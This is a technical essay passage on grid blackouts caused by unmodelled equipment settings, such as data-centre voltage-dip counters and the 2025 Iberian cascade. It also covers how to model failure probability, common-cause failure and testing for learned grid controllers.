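On 10 July 2024 a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia and caused a permanent fault. Many faults are temporary, so automatic equipment reconnects a tripped line after a pause. Each attempt renewed this fault, and the grid had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Relays cleared every fault correctly, but about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load switched to backup power.

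NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, attributes most of this loss to another counter. Software at many data centres counted voltage dips and switched the sites to backup power after a set number, typically three within a minute. The sites then stayed on backup until someone reconnected them by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours.

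The dips came in three pairs. If the pairs had been more than a minute apart, no minute would have contained three dips, and a counter with the typical setting would not have operated. The data centres' owners and the utility had each chosen reasonable rules, which did harm only in combination. The counters worked as intended, so the cause was again an unreported setting, not a defect. Power Magazine points out that a data centre's own log would not show such a switch as a problem.

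Grid operators had not anticipated this loss of load. Engineers had historically planned for sudden, large losses of generation, but not for losses of load on this scale. NERC recommended that utilities require models of how large loads respond to disturbances, and consider these loads when they set the timing of automatic reconnection. NERC (2026) reviewed how cryptocurrency mines, another type of large computing load, reduce their demand after normal faults.

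Data centres in the same area again dropped about 1,500 megawatts of load in February 2025, and a much larger loss followed on 22 July 2026. According to preliminary findings from PJM, which operates the grid there, a 230-kilovolt line failed and its protection cleared the fault normally. About 2,970 megawatts of data-centre load then switched to backup power, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 megawatts to switch. PJM put the overall loss at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of those two figures.

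PJM described a single fault in 2026, and one dip cannot trigger a counter that needs three. A planner who had only added the 2024 counter to a model would have represented the 2024 disturbance correctly but would probably have missed most of the 2026 loss.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Rising voltage also contributed to the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. A generator that disconnects can no longer help hold the voltage down, and lines that carry less power as a result can push it up further. The higher voltage can then cause other generators to disconnect.

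The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut off all demand in Spain (25,638 megawatts) and Portugal (5,900 megawatts) in a cascade that lasted about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. An expert panel published its final report in March 2026. A summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), states that this was the first blackout on the continental grid in which generators disconnected in a cascade as voltage rose.

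The panel blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, rapid reductions in generator output, and differences in how voltage was regulated. No single defect or unreported setting explains the blackout. Some generators may have operated as their owners intended, in conditions that weak operating practice helped to create. The blackout is therefore weaker evidence than the South Australian one about software missing from models. With more accurate models of each power plant, operators might have foreseen the danger, but they would still have lacked the necessary voltage control.

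There was also a public argument over whether renewable energy was to blame. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, rejects the idea that too much renewable energy caused the collapse. It matters more to modellers that OPA and the Cornell model cannot represent this kind of cascade, because they hold voltages fixed. The panel recommended better monitoring of the grid's behaviour, closer exchange of data, and changes to operating practice.

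### Checking models against recorded disturbances

Before the South Australian blackout, operators had a procedure for checking models. An owner who wanted to connect a wind farm had to submit a computer model of it, which AEMO used to study severe faults under different conditions. After construction, the owner compared the model's results with commissioning tests and measurements from real disturbances.

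This procedure could not have revealed the counters. Engineers rarely create a fault on a working grid to test a wind farm, because it puts equipment and customers at risk. Instead, they wait for natural faults and compare the recorded response with the simulated one. No wind farm had reported trouble with repeated faults, so a model without a counter could match the records. European test laboratories can subject a single turbine to artificial voltage dips, but AEMO understood that nobody had used these tests for several faults in quick succession.

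As with OPA, a model's match with past records is weak evidence about new kinds of disturbance. Wind farm models are easier to check because engineers can compare them with the response of a particular plant, but nobody had tested for six voltage dips in two minutes.

NERC's 2017 report recommended that engineers simulating a whole interconnected grid use standard generic models with each plant's actual settings, and that local planners use more detailed models from the manufacturers. Anyone can read a generic model, but it contains only the functions its developers included. A manufacturer's model can be much closer to the real software, though the manufacturer may not want competitors to see how it works.

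### Sealed manufacturer models

Manufacturers can protect their designs by supplying a sealed model, a compiled program that an engineer can run but not read. The engineer sets the voltage at the plant's connection to the grid, and the program calculates the plant's response. The engineer can then test how the plant behaves in a particular disturbance and how it interacts with other equipment.

Suppose a sealed model contains a counter with a limit of five voltage dips. An engineer who tests one dip at a time will never trigger it, whatever the depth and duration of each dip. Six dips in quick succession will trigger it. Anyone who has read about the 2016 South Australia blackout would know to test for this, but engineers had little reason to try it before then.

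Testing every possibility is not practical. With five depths and four durations, there are 20 kinds of dip, so testing them singly takes 20 runs. With ten possible intervals between dips, the number of different six-dip sequences is

20⁶ × 10⁵ = 6.4 × 10¹²

Running these at a thousand a second would take about 200 years, whereas an engineer who could read the code might find the counter in an afternoon. Sealed models are therefore good for checking a suspected behaviour but poor for discovering an unsuspected one.

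A sealed model can also leave out part of the real software, as the wind farm models did. Testing the model will not reveal the missing part, and the engineer cannot inspect the code to check that it is complete. The installed equipment may also have different settings from the model, or a later version of the software. If two manufacturers bought a component from the same supplier, their apparently separate models could share a flaw.

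NERC found that a data centre's response depends on equipment from numerous suppliers and on its owner's choices, such as how many voltage dips to allow before disconnecting. One manufacturer's sealed model of the backup power supply could therefore be correct and still omit the counter that disconnected most of the load in 2024.

Playing recorded faults into real equipment, as the solar manufacturers did after the Blue Cut fire, avoids some of these problems because it tests the actual hardware and software. The method found an error that the task force's grid simulation could not represent. However, the engineers already had recordings of the fault that triggered the error. To find the next error this way, someone would have to choose the right waveform in advance.

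Operators can also plan for a shared flaw without knowing what it is. AEMO observed that a feature or fault in one model of generator could disconnect many plants at once, and it proposed a process for managing these "type" risks. An operator that knew which plants use the same equipment could keep enough reserve power to cover losing all of them. This guards against one form of common-cause failure, but reserves are expensive, and the operator would still have to judge which plants are similar enough to fail together.

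### Rules for data centres, 2025–2026

PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for wind and solar plants in 2019, after those plants disconnected during minor disturbances. Data centres had no comparable requirement. In August 2026 PJM reported that data centres were not yet subject to NERC's reliability standards, so NERC could not compel their owners to change settings or submit models.

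NERC had started with voluntary measures. It set up a task force on large loads in August 2024 and published a white paper on their risks in July 2025. It also issued a recommendation, which Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation* describes, on how to study, connect and commission them. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss, FERC ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for computing loads because it wanted greater certainty than a voluntary timetable offered. NERC must submit the first standards by 31 December 2026. They will not set the voltages or frequencies that a data centre must tolerate, and PJM expects those requirements in 2027.

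Like the relay loadability rule, a ride-through requirement prohibits a known harmful response, so an operator need not understand all of the software. But it covers only the disturbances it specifies. In South Australia, every dip was within the turbines' design limits, but the performance standards did not specify how many successive dips a turbine had to survive. In a 2017 report, NERC asked whether a new standard should let inverters lock themselves out after a set number of trips. The standards did not cover data centres, where counters disconnected more than 1,000 megawatts in 2024.

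## Representing a learned controller with unknown failures

A learned controller has no written rules for an engineer to read, unlike the inverters, wind turbines and data centres that disconnected between 2016 and 2026. To include one in a blackout simulation, a modeller can borrow from the relay models and give it a probability of acting wrongly when some event exposes a hidden failure. This requires more parameters than a relay does, and there is little data for estimating them.

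### Where learned controllers act and where they advise

Most learned software in grid operation still makes forecasts or advises people. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes tools that forecast the charge in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers. It mentions reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, only as a possible future use. Argonne National Laboratory's GridMind uses language models to suggest strategies to operators and takes its numbers from conventional, tested tools. Several of the 278 research projects that the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026 also concern grid operation, according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

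The software that takes actions mostly controls customers' equipment. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes programs that adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that AI in China schedules when some electric cars charge and when they feed power back, within limits that the drivers set. The cars are part of virtual power plants, which coordinate many small devices as if they were one power station. China's virtual power plants could adjust up to 20.4 gigawatts in June 2026, but that figure includes any that AI doesn't schedule.

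The line between advising and acting is not always clear. A large model called Lingxi has run in Shenzhen's dispatch centre for a year, according to *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026), an article in *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报). Lingxi filters 20,000 to 30,000 alarms a day, which has cut the number a dispatcher monitors from about 750 to fewer than 50. It also checks switching orders, and in 2026 it became part of the scheme that restores power automatically after a fault. The article does not state whether Lingxi or a person issues the final command. Even if Lingxi only advises, it could filter out an alarm that mattered, leaving the dispatcher in much the same position as FirstEnergy's operators in 2003.

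Researchers have gone further in simulation. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026), in *MARL2Grid-TR*, worked with transmission operators on a benchmark in which several learned controllers switch lines and adjust generators on a simulated grid. Luce (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning on a Real-World Power Grid Control Problem*, trained a program to decide whether to trip a line or wait, as a relay does. Such controllers do well on benchmarks, but *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes their use on real grids as limited, mainly for safety reasons. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) draws on a learned controller that has run real equipment in a research factory's energy system.

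*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that field uses of reinforcement learning are rare outside games, language models and robotics, and that few are adequately documented. A modeller therefore has nothing like NERC's misoperation counts to start from.

### Distance from training as the exposing condition

In the Cornell model, a relay's hidden failure is exposed when a neighbouring line trips. A learned controller could fail in any grid state that its training did not cover, so the closest substitute for the neighbouring trip is the distance between the present state and the training conditions.

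Suppose the controller measures line loading and voltage. Let z₁ and z₂ be the number of standard deviations by which each differs from its average in the training data, and let r be the correlation between them. A common measure of distance, the Mahalanobis distance d, is then

d² = (z₁² − 2 r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Heavy loading usually pulls voltage down, so suppose r is −0.9. If loading is 1.5 standard deviations above average and voltage is 1.5 below, d is about 1.5. If both are 1.5 above average, d is about 6.7. In the second state, neither measurement is unusual by itself, but the controller has rarely received the two together as inputs.

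The measure depends on which quantities the modeller includes. The wind turbines in South Australia stopped because of the number of voltage dips, not the depth of any one. A distance based on the voltage at one instant would have been no larger at the sixth dip than at the first. To detect the difference, the modeller would have to include the recent history of each measurement, but that makes the training data much sparser, so almost every state looks unusual.

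Distance from the training conditions also exposes learned controllers over a wider area than a neighbouring trip exposes relays. A relay's region of vulnerability is a physical area, while the equivalent for a learned controller is a set of grid conditions. A fall in frequency reaches every device on an interconnected grid within seconds, so it could put all copies of a controller off-distribution (outside their training conditions) at the same time.

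To set this part of the model, a modeller needs the training data, or at least a summary of the conditions it covers. Manufacturers that seal their models may not want to release either. The modeller also needs recorded disturbances to check whether failures become more common as d increases.

### How often the controller fails and what it does

The probability of a wrong action can follow the same shape as the Cornell model's misoperation curve:

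- p_near, a small constant, when d is below d₁
- p_near + (p_far − p_near)(d − d₁) / (d₂ − d₁) when d is between d₁ and d₂
- p_far when d is d₂ or more.

If p_near is 0.001, p_far is 0.2, d₁ is 3 and d₂ is 7 (all invented values), the example controller fails 0.1% of the time in the first state and about 19% in the second.

The Cornell curve rises to 1, but there is no reason to assume p_far does. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained controllers on a 200-bus grid model with errors of up to 20% in every line's impedance, then tested them on the correct model. The controllers still brought voltages back within limits almost as efficiently as possible, although power losses were somewhat higher. The curve is nearly flat for that kind of distance but might be steep for another, such as a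 distorted waveform, so using one curve for all kinds is a crude approximation.

Testers could estimate the curve from simulated tests grouped by distance, if they record successes as well as failures. Relay records usually lack successes.

The simulation should decide at random whether the controller fails in a given condition, then keep that result until the condition changes instead of drawing again at every exposure. Most trained controllers give the same output whenever they receive the same input, so a controller that fails in some condition will keep failing while that condition lasts. Meyur's simulation similarly keeps a relay defective throughout a run.

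A misoperating relay can only trip wrongly or fail to trip, so the modeller knows what it does. A learned controller can choose among many actions. One that Shi and colleagues tested could choose among 625 combinations of generator voltages, and another could choose any value in a continuous range. The layer therefore needs a distribution over the wrong actions the controller might take.

The four-bus grid shows how much the outcome depends on this distribution. Line 2–4 is out, line 1–4 carries 200 megawatts, and the path through bus 3 carries 100. A controller that can open lines then wrongly opens one of the remaining four.

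| Line opened | Effect | Load lost (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | None, since the line already leads nowhere | 0 |
| 1–3 or 3–4 | Line 1–4 has to carry 300, above its limit of 220 | 300 |
| 1–4 | The path through bus 3 has to carry 300 | 300 |

The losses are for the case where the overloaded line trips before anyone sheds load. If the controller is equally likely to open any of the four lines, a wrong action causes an average loss of 225 megawatts. If it always opens line 1–2, a wrong action causes no loss. The same 1% failure probability can therefore give an expected loss anywhere from zero to 3 megawatts per exposure.

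The best source for the distribution of a failing controller's actions is a log of what it did in failed tests. Choosing uniformly among all possible actions is easier, but it assumes that training has no influence on what the controller does when it fails. A controller that has learned to open lines to relieve overloads will probably also open lines when it fails.

### Failures that several copies share

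The last piece is dependence. Suppose that a disturbance exposes 20 controllers and that each fails with probability 0.01. If they fail independently, the chance that five or more fail together is

Σ C(20, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(20−k), for k from 5 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k controllers from 20. This comes to about 1.4 in a million.

Reliability engineers have long known that such sums are too optimistic for devices that share a design, a supplier or a maintenance crew. In the 1970s Karl Fleming introduced the beta-factor method for safety equipment in nuclear plants. It divides a device's failure probability p into two parts:

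- βp, from causes that make every device fail together
- (1 − β)p, from causes that affect one device at a time.

With β at 0.1, the shared part is 0.001 and the individual part is 0.009. Five or more independent failures become even rarer, but the shared defect makes all 20 controllers fail once in 1,000 exposures. Five or more therefore fail together about 700 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

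| β | At least one of 20 fails | Five or more fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2% | 1 in 730,000 |
| 0.01 | 18.1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.1 | 16.6% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1 in 100 |

The average number of failures per exposure is about 0.2 in every row, so a utility could not use it to estimate β. Counting incidents, meaning exposures with at least one failure, would be even more misleading. Incidents become rarer as β rises, so the fleet looks safer until all of it fails at once.

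β could be very high for copies of one controller, because they have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and will respond identically to the same input. Copies at different substations receive different inputs, which lowers β, but a disturbance that raises or lowers voltages across a region makes those inputs more alike. A modeller should therefore probably let β rise with d, as p does.

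To estimate β, engineers would need records of how many copies each disturbance exposed and how many of those failed. The counts for South Australia's wind farms and Virginia's data centres suggest that β was near 1 for equipment with identical counters once the number of voltage dips reached the counters' limit.

### How many tests it takes

If a controller has never failed, its failure probability might still be well above zero. Suppose it passes n independent exposures. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a run of n successes would have only a 5% chance:

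(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that p is below 0.01 therefore takes about 300 exposures without a failure, and showing that p is below 0.001 takes about 3,000. A single failure in 300 exposures would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The exposures have to be independent and resemble the dangerous conditions. A utility with 20 copies of a controller might reach 300 exposures after only 15 disturbances. That is a reasonable amount of evidence about defects in individual units, but all 20 copies meet each disturbance together, so a defect they share has been tested only 15 times. The upper bound on its probability is 18%.

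The best published test has this problem. Shi and colleagues trained a controller on a model of New England's grid with about 1,200 buses, using 20 selected cases in which one or two lines were out. They then tested it on 5,000 scenarios that combined ten new cases with varying loads and generation. It corrected every voltage violation in one step. If the scenarios were independent, the upper bound on the failure probability p would be 0.06%. But if success depends mainly on which lines are out, the test amounts to only ten trials and the upper bound is about 26%. The right bound is probably in between, since loads and generation also matter.

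The researchers chose the ten cases for their variety and difficulty, which makes the result more convincing than ten easy cases would. But the 3/n formula assumes a random sample, and they did not draw the cases at random from the disturbances that New England will face. All the tests also used power-flow calculations, so they don't show how the controller would respond to six voltage dips in two minutes.

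A developer can easily run 300 or 3,000 simulated exposures, but it is hard to tell whether they resemble the dangerous conditions when nobody knows what those conditions are.

### What counts as a wrong action

An investigator can check whether a relay acted as its settings required. The Sammis–Star relay did so, even though its trip was harmful. A learned controller may have no such specification. Its developers trained it to increase a score, called the reward, but the reward usually applies to results rather than particular actions.

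Shi and colleagues' experiments show how much the right action can depend on the reward. Their basic version rewards a controller for keeping every voltage between 95% and 105% of normal. With that reward alone, the controller moved all 17 of the transformers it could adjust in 2,605 of 10,000 test cases. In one experiment they added a bonus for leaving equipment alone. As they increased the bonus, the controller moved fewer transformers and still controlled the voltages. Moving all 17 was acceptable under the basic reward but became wasteful once the bonus was added.

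One way around this is to define a wrong action by its consequences. A simulation can repeat a disturbance with the controller switched off, and count the action as wrong if it increased the load lost by more than, say, 50 megawatts. This works without a specification, but p then depends on the threshold and on the rest of the grid. If a utility strengthens one line, some of the controller's actions may no longer count as wrong, and p falls even though the controller is the same. OPA's p1 has a similar weakness, since it depends on how many lines the modeller includes.

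Developers can also restore part of a specification. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* proposes a filter of fixed rules that checks each action before it takes effect and blocks unsafe ones. An action that violates a rule but passes the filter is then clearly a defect, as it would be for a relay. But the filter has to predict what each action will do, and its predictions can share the flaws of the controller's training. If the filter and the training both rely on a grid model that omits the wind farms' dip counters, the filter will approve actions that are safe only while the wind farms stay connected.

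Harm can also occur without any wrong action. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) simulates a grid in which generators and companies that buy power for customers each pursue their own profit. Some of these operators have AI, modelled as a change in how they make decisions and not as a chance of failure. When AI let its users consider more options and information, the grid did well until too many operators had it, and then tended to settle at a worse result. The other simulated uses of AI did not have this effect.

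This exploratory working paper used a single algorithm, so it is weak evidence about real grids. But it describes a mechanism that a hidden-failure layer would leave out, because no single operator in the simulation has a defect to expose.

### What survives retraining

Relay records can build up over decades, because a relay with the same settings should respond today as it did ten years ago. But developers of a learned controller will want to retrain it as the grid changes, and ERCOT expects machine-learning models for power systems to need continuous tuning for this reason. Each new version may lose old failures and gain new ones, so the previous version's record is only indirect evidence about the new one.

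Engineers who rely on real disturbances will collect trials slowly. Suppose a fleet meets six unusual disturbances a year and its developers retrain it annually. Each version then has at most six trials of a shared defect. If it passes all six, the upper bound on its failure probability is still 39%, and collecting 300 trials would take 50 years without retraining.

However, unlike a relay in a substation, a new version of a program can be tested on every recorded disturbance in an afternoon. Retraining makes the record of the old version's responses out of date, but engineers can still use the recorded disturbances. After 50 years, they could test a new version on all 300 on its first day. The replay would have to simulate how the grid responds to the controller, since the controller's first action changes what it measures next. The developers would also have to keep some disturbances out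 of the training data, because success on a disturbance the controller has trained on shows little about how it would handle a new one.

Utilities also change relay settings and replace old relays with computerised ones, so a misoperation rate from the 1980s is a poor guide to how often a modern relay misoperates. In this respect, learned controllers differ from relays mainly in how quickly they change.

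### Whether different controllers fail together

Using controllers from several manufacturers may not stop them from failing together, even if they don't share weights. Software engineers tested a similar safeguard in the 1980s, when some proposed having several teams write the same safety program independently and taking the majority output.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs and checked the answers against a reference program. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. Yet two or more failed together on 1,255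 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Some inputs were harder than others, and programmers who worked separately made mistakes on the same ones.

At most eight of the 27 programs failed on any one input. The beta-factor method would be too pessimistic here, because it assumes a shared cause affects every device. Later versions of the method allow for causes that affect only some devices, but they need more data.

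*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured something similar in language models by comparing the wrong answers of pairs of models on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. In the larger set, having the same developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, other things being equal, and having the same basic architecture raised it by about 8. Buying models from different companies would therefore remove only a small part of the agreement.

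These figures do not give a value for β, because Kim and colleagues measured how often models agree once both are wrong, and β concerns how often they are wrong together. The agreement rate is more relevant to the distribution of wrong actions, since it suggests that controllers that fail together may take the same harmful action. Twenty controllers that all shed load when demand is already too low would do more damage than twenty whose errors partly cancel.

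Other tests come closer to measuring β. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in a comparison failed on 160 of about 12,000 questions. If each model were wrong half the time, independently of the others, there would almost never be even one question that all 37 failed. A few of the 160 may have mistakes in the answer key, which would make every good model appear to fail. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Fifteen independent models that were each right only 70% of the time would have reached about 95% by voting.

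More accurate models also made more similar errors in Kim and colleagues' data, even when their developers and architectures differed. If the same is true of controllers, better training could lower p while raising β. Suppose p falls from 0.01 to 0.005 and β rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Each controller fails half as often, but the chance that all 20 fail together is still 1 in 1,000.

Exam questions are too different from voltage control for the percentages to transfer, but the reason for the similarity may transfer better. Language models learn from much the same text, and grid controllers often learn from the same few simulators. According to *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), one family of benchmarks, Learning to Run a Power Network, standardized the problem of switching lines. If such a simulator leaves out some feature of the real grid, every controller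 trained on it will first encounter that feature in operation.

### The case for a fitted probability

OPA reproduced the long-run pattern of western blackouts with a fitted probability, and the same approach could work for learned controllers. A planner who wants to know how many large blackouts to expect in 30 years doesn't need to know why each controller failed. As with OPA, the records used to fit the probability would also include kinds of failure that nobody had foreseen.

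Retraining is less of an obstacle to estimating failures over decades than to forecasting them for next year. Suppose that one version in ten has a flaw that makes every copy fail in 10% of exposures, and that the other nine versions have none. The average failure rate is 1%, so with ten exposures a year and a new version every year, the planner should expect about three mass failures in 30 years. The average is less useful for next year alone, because that year's version will have a failure rate of either zero or 10%.

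This argument is sound for a mature technology, as long as the model also lets copies fail together. It requires records from a period when the number of controllers, their tasks and their developers' methods changed slowly. Learned controllers have no such records yet. If their use spreads quickly, the first ten years of data will describe a grid that has since changed, and a failure probability fitted to 20 controllers may not apply to 200.

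### The case for a range

A modeller without failure records can still check which conclusions hold for every plausible failure probability. A utility could use a ranking like the one Thorp and Wang made of New York's relays to find where a learned controller needs the most supervision.

Some conclusions hardly depend on the failure probability. Suppose that a shared flaw makes all 20 controllers fail together once in 1,000 exposures, and ignore individual failures. The utility could split the fleet into two groups of ten with unrelated software, each group as likely to fail as the original fleet. The chance of losing at least ten controllers doubles to 2 in 1,000, while the chance of losing all 20 falls to 1 in a million. If the grid can survive the loss of ten but not of 20, the split is a large improvement, but if the grid collapses at ten, the split makes matters worse. This is true whether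 the original figure is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50. The utility needs to find out how many controllers the grid can lose, which it can do with ordinary simulations.

Knight and Leveson's result suggests that the two groups would not be fully independent. If they shared a tenth of their flaws, the chance of losing all 20 would be about 1 in 10,000. That is 100 times higher than in the first calculation but still ten times lower than with a single fleet, so the conclusion still holds.

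Ranges are less helpful when the decision depends on the number itself. Estimates of the Cornell model's p already varied widely with the assumptions behind them. For 20 learned controllers with p at 0.01, the chance that five or more fail together varies by a factor of about 7,000 as β goes from 0 to 1. A range that wide tells a regulator very little about whether the risk is acceptable. Readers may also take the middle of the range as an estimate and mistake an assumed value for a measured one.

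### The case against using a probability

The most serious objection is that a probability averages over the conditions an engineer most needs to know. Suppose all 20 controllers fail after a certain sequence of voltage dips and at no other time, and one exposure in 100 includes this sequence. Each controller's failure probability is then 0.01. A model with independent failures would give a 1 in 730,000 chance of losing five or more, but the true chance is 1 in 100.

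Setting β to 1 corrects this frequency but not the timing. Suppose the sequence occurs only when two lines are already out, which is true of 2% of exposures, and that the grid can survive the loss of all 20 controllers at any other time. A simulation that spreads the mass failures evenly over all exposures will give a blackout rate of 0.01 × 0.02, or 2 in 10,000. The real rate is 1 in 100, 50 times higher, because every mass failure happens when the grid cannot survive it. The example is extreme, but RAND raises the same concern, warning that AI could make erratic decisions in emergencies that are rare in its training data.

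Replacing a constant p with one that rises with distance from training answers part of the objection. If the distance includes the number of recent dips, the simulation will concentrate the failures in the right exposures. But an engineer who knew to include that number could have tested the controller on repeated dips and found the flaw directly. The layer is therefore most accurate for failures whose triggers somebody already suspects. A broader measure of distance might still rise during repeated dips even if nobody had thought of dip counters, which would be an advantage over a list of known failures. Researchers could use the recordings from South Australia and California to test whether such measures rise before real failures on a grid.

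The objection is strongest when people use the probability to decide that a fleet is safe. It is weaker against the comparison between one fleet and two, which already assumes that every copy can fail at once.

Modellers who reject assigning a probability to the controller's failures can use other methods. In a worst-case envelope, they assume that every copy of the controller takes the most harmful action its equipment allows, and check whether the grid survives. In a policy ensemble, they run several separately trained controllers through the same simulation. Conditions in which the controllers act differently are ones where training has not settled what a controller will do. In a search for failures, they use an optimisation program to find the grid conditions in which the controller causes the greatest loss.
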